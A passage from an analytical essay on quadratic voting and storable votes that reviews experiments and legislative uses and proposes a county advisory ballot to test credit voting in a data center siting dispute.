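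A survey can identify people who feel strongly without showing that giving weight to strength of feeling leads to better decisions. Casella and Sanchez come closest to testing whether it does in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through an online labor market and asked about four initiatives being prepared for the November ballot. These would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools, required state police to report undocumented immigrants, made teachers wait longer for tenure, and required a public vote on large infrastructure bonds.

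Everyone first voted yes or no on each of the four initiatives and divided 100 points among them by importance. Half then got storable votes, which gave them one bonus vote to add to any initiative. The other half got a simplified quadratic ballot, which let them cast one vote on each initiative or skip some to cast heavier votes on the rest.

| Choice on the quadratic ballot | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
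|---|---|---|
| All four initiatives | 1 | 4 |
| Three | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Two | 1.5 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 2 |

To give people a reason to take the vote seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organization that supported any initiative that passed.

The researchers measured welfare by adding up the points of everyone on the winning side. Suppose supporters of an initiative give it 6,000 points and opponents give it 4,000. The best decision then yields 6,000 points, while tossing a coin yields 5,000 on average. On a scale where the best decision scores 100% and a coin toss scores 0%, picking the opponents' side scores −100%. Everyone has the same 100 points, so nobody counts for more than anyone else overall.

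Neither system changed any result in the actual vote. But each group provided only one set of elections, so Casella and Sanchez simulated more. They drew a new electorate at random from the people in a group, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and counted the votes. They repeated this 10,000 times.

Across these simulations, the side with fewer voters won at least one initiative 35% of the time with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting. Storable votes raised the welfare score from 72% under majority rule to 86%, and quadratic voting raised it from 95% to 98%. These figures don't compare the two systems fairly, because majority rule happened to do much worse in the storable votes group, leaving far more room for improvement. Casella and Sanchez pooled the two groups and simulated both systems on everyone. They averaged the results over three assumptions about how people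 vote, ranging from a model of their observed choices to the best possible use of the votes.

| Pooled simulations | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority wins at least one initiative | Never | 18% | 34% |
| Welfare score | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Welfare falls, when a minority wins | – | 14% | 13% |

Quadratic voting and storable votes both did better than majority rule on average, but none of the differences in the welfare score were statistically significant. About one in seven minority victories left people worse off overall. Such mistakes occurred in about 4% of simulations under quadratic voting and 2.5% under storable votes, because minorities won more often under quadratic voting.

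People also made more mistakes than the pooled figures suggest. When the simulations copied the choices people actually made, which was possible only in the separate groups, welfare fell in 28% of the cases where a minority won with storable votes and in 36% of those with quadratic voting. The immigration initiative shows how this can happen. In the storable-votes group, its supporters gave it more points in total, but its opponents cast more bonus votes against it than its supporters cast for it. About a quarter of the group didn't use the bonus vote on the initiative they had rated most important. The vote on the immigration initiative was so close (129 to 125 before bonus votes) that a handful of such people affected the result.

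### Why storable votes were more cautious

Under storable votes, the regular votes keep the result close to majority rule, but the quadratic ballot had no regular votes. About 40% of people put all their voting power on one of the four initiatives, although only 24% should have done so given their own points. They gave up any say on the other three, which smaller groups could then win.

Casella and Sanchez checked this explanation by simulating the original quadratic group again with regular votes added to the quadratic ballot. Minority victories fell from 30% to 19%, and the share of those victories that lowered welfare fell from 31% to 18%. The welfare score barely changed, because most of the victories that disappeared had made little difference to welfare either way.

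The later simulations also change how to read the earlier version, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), which reported that quadratic voting caused harmful minority victories more often and attributed this to the particular weights chosen. The simulations suggest that a county worried about such mistakes could keep a regular vote on every question and let people add to it. A single bonus vote does this and takes much less explaining.

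Casella and Sanchez chose initiatives because they were unlikely to end in a landslide, and in a close contest a small difference in intensity can change the result. Most town votes on data centers weren't close, so the experiment is an imperfect model of a siting dispute. Its measure of welfare also relied on people's own reports, and only the fixed total of 100 points limited how much they could exaggerate.

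### Legislators, councils and city budgets

Public bodies have used quadratic voting mainly to rank spending proposals. In 2018, each Democrat in the Colorado House got 15 votes for 15 bills. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* reports that this produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. (Plural voting is the group's newer name for quadratic voting.) The following year, 41 House Democrats used quadratic voting, with 100 tokens each to spend on 107 bills. The caucus got a clear ranking, and BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that nobody put all their tokens on a single bill.

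Drawing lots would also produce a clear ranking, so a clear ranking isn't necessarily a correct one. Nobody compared this one with an independent measure of what members wanted. It also helped that the voters belonged to one party, knew one another and would be bargaining again the next year. In these ways they closely resembled the legislature that Kendall and Carey admired.

The arrangement ended in a court challenge, which Colorado Politics described in *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023). A Denver judge ruled the system illegal in January 2024, according to Goodland, in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*. The objection was that members had voted anonymously, while Colorado's open-meetings law requires legislators to do public business in public. A county board that used credits among its own members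 could face the same complaint. Residents who fill in an advisory ballot could keep theirs secret because they are not officials.

Nashville's council used the method to sort budget requests. Its budget chair, Burkley Allen, said the method replaced a list of "things that got two votes each", according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in Nashville*. In Harlem, residents of one New York City council district used it to choose local projects online, with identity checks to prevent anyone from voting twice. The organizers concluded in RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* that access to the vote and understanding of it mattered most. Both accounts come from RadicalxChange, which supplied the software, and they are better evidence of whether people can use such a ballot than of whether it leads to better choices.

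Some independent studies have asked voters which kinds of ballot they prefer, but not about quadratic ballots. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 imaginary city projects six times, using a different format each time. The students thought that ranking five projects and distributing ten points captured their preferences best, and ranking was their clear favorite for a city to use. Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, built a quadratic ballot but tested only a simpler one, on which a second point uses up no more of a voter's allowance than the first. Of the 27 students who responded, 75% preferred this simpler ballot to ranking. But when asked in general terms, they leaned toward simple methods over accurate ones.

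So people seem willing to do some extra work to express how much they care, up to a point. But students choosing imaginary projects are a poor guide to how much work a 75-year-old would accept when using a calculator to fill out a mailed ballot.

Newer work has not filled the gap. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* describes a pilot in which Bassetti, Chen and Dias observed municipal decision-makers using both quadratic and ordinary surveys. The pilot offers only descriptive evidence, so it can't show whether quadratic voting improves policy-making or decision outcomes. The European Union is funding a computer simulation of quadratic voting in cities, according to CORDIS, its research database. The largest recent trial with real money is on Gitcoin, where Miller and colleagues studied donations to projects that faced no local opposition.

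### What changes in a siting dispute

The people in these experiments had little to gain by exaggerating. At most they could influence a $100 prize or a $250 donation, and nobody was campaigning to sway how they spent their credits. A landowner who stands to make $10 million has a much stronger reason to learn the rules and teach them to others.

Suppose a quadratic voting ballot covers ten local issues and gives each resident 100 credits. A resident who spreads the credits evenly casts about three votes on the data center, while one who spends them all on it casts ten. If a campaign persuades 100 supporters to switch from spreading their credits to spending them all on the data center, their total rises from 316 votes to 1,000, the same gain as recruiting 216 more supporters who spread their credits evenly. The 100 supporters give up their say on the other nine issues, which is a real sacrifice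 if one of those is whether their children's school closes, but hardly any if all nine are minor matters such as park benches.

An official couldn't easily tell this campaign from sincere strong feeling, because a family that cares only about the data center would also cast ten votes. Miller and colleagues suggest a way to apply their discount for linked supporters to votes as well. An option's vote total is the square root of what their older funding formula would pay it, so the discounted total is the square root of the discounted payment. If four people spend one credit each, the older formula pays 16, which gives four votes. If the discount cut the 16 to 9, they would have three votes. Miller and colleagues did not test this on a ballot.

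Surveys and actual votes also differ in who takes part. Survey companies pay people to participate, including people who barely care. Kaplow and Kominers (2016) point out in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that the theory behind quadratic voting mostly assumes everybody votes. In practice, only some people do, and their reasons for voting may also affect how many votes they buy. If people with mild views stay home, a credit ballot will count intensity twice, once through turnout and again through credits.

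The choice of other issues on the ballot can also affect how strongly people seem to feel about one of them. In their 2022 draft, Cavaillé and colleagues found that 43% of people who favored gun control cast three or more votes for it, while only 13% of those who opposed it cast that many against. This contradicts the common belief, shared by Hill, that opponents of gun control are the intense minority. That belief may be wrong, but the list also included a border wall and a cap on federal spending, and conservatives may have spent their credits on those. With a different list, the same people might have looked much more intense about guns.

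Finally, a large enough majority can still defeat a minority that spends all its credits on one issue. With ten issues, a supporter who spends every credit on the data center has about 3.2 times as many votes on it as an opponent who spreads credits evenly. Even if all supporters and opponents voted this way, supporters would need at least 24% of the voters to win. They had about 20% in Wilmington, so they would still have lost there.

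### A ballot that a county could try

A county could learn a lot without letting credits decide anything. Suppose its board expects to rule on a data center in six months, and on nine other matters within the year, such as a school closure, a road levy and a new subdivision. It mails every voter an advisory ballot on all ten. Everyone answers yes or no on each, and the board sees those answers. A random half also say how important each issue is to them, and the other half get 100 credits.

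The board also tells a random half of each group that it will see their importance ratings or credits before it rules. It tells the rest that a university will keep theirs sealed until after the ruling. Comparing the two halves would show how much people exaggerate when it might help them, which none of the experiments measured. Someone other than the developer or the board's majority should choose the list of issues. Some credit ballots should replace one major issue with another, to test whether the result depends on the list.

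The county would then need to observe people doing something that takes effort. The university could record who sends a written comment on the project and who comes to the hearing and, with their permission, link this to their ballots. It should also record how far each person lives from the site and whether they depend on a well. Using donations to campaign groups as the measure would raise the legal problem that Cavaillé and colleagues ran into.

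| What to check | Would count for credits | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and attendance | Credits predict them better than importance ratings do | Credits do no better |
| Personal exposure | Opponents near the site cast more votes than opponents far away | Distance makes no difference |
| Whether the board will see the answers | The balance between the sides stays about the same | One side's votes jump |
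| Replacing another issue on the list | The same side stays ahead | The lead changes |
| Mistakes and unreturned ballots | Rare, and similar across age and education | Common among older or less educated voters |

This would require a large population. Cavaillé and colleagues could distinguish credits from importance ratings with over 1,100 people per version, but not with about 500. Four groups of 1,200 would require 4,800 completed ballots, which is more than the number of residents in Saline Township. A county of 24,000 people would need replies from about a quarter of its adults. A larger county could add a version with a single bonus vote, which may be nearly as informative and would be much easier to explain.

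The results could easily be mixed. If credits predicted behavior no better than importance ratings, the county should use the ratings, unless people exaggerated those much more once the board was watching. If both sides exaggerated equally, the vote totals would be inflated but the balance between them would still be informative. The worst result for credits would be exaggeration on only one side, especially the side with a paid campaign. The ballot would then be measuring organization, which a board can already judge from attendance at its meetings.
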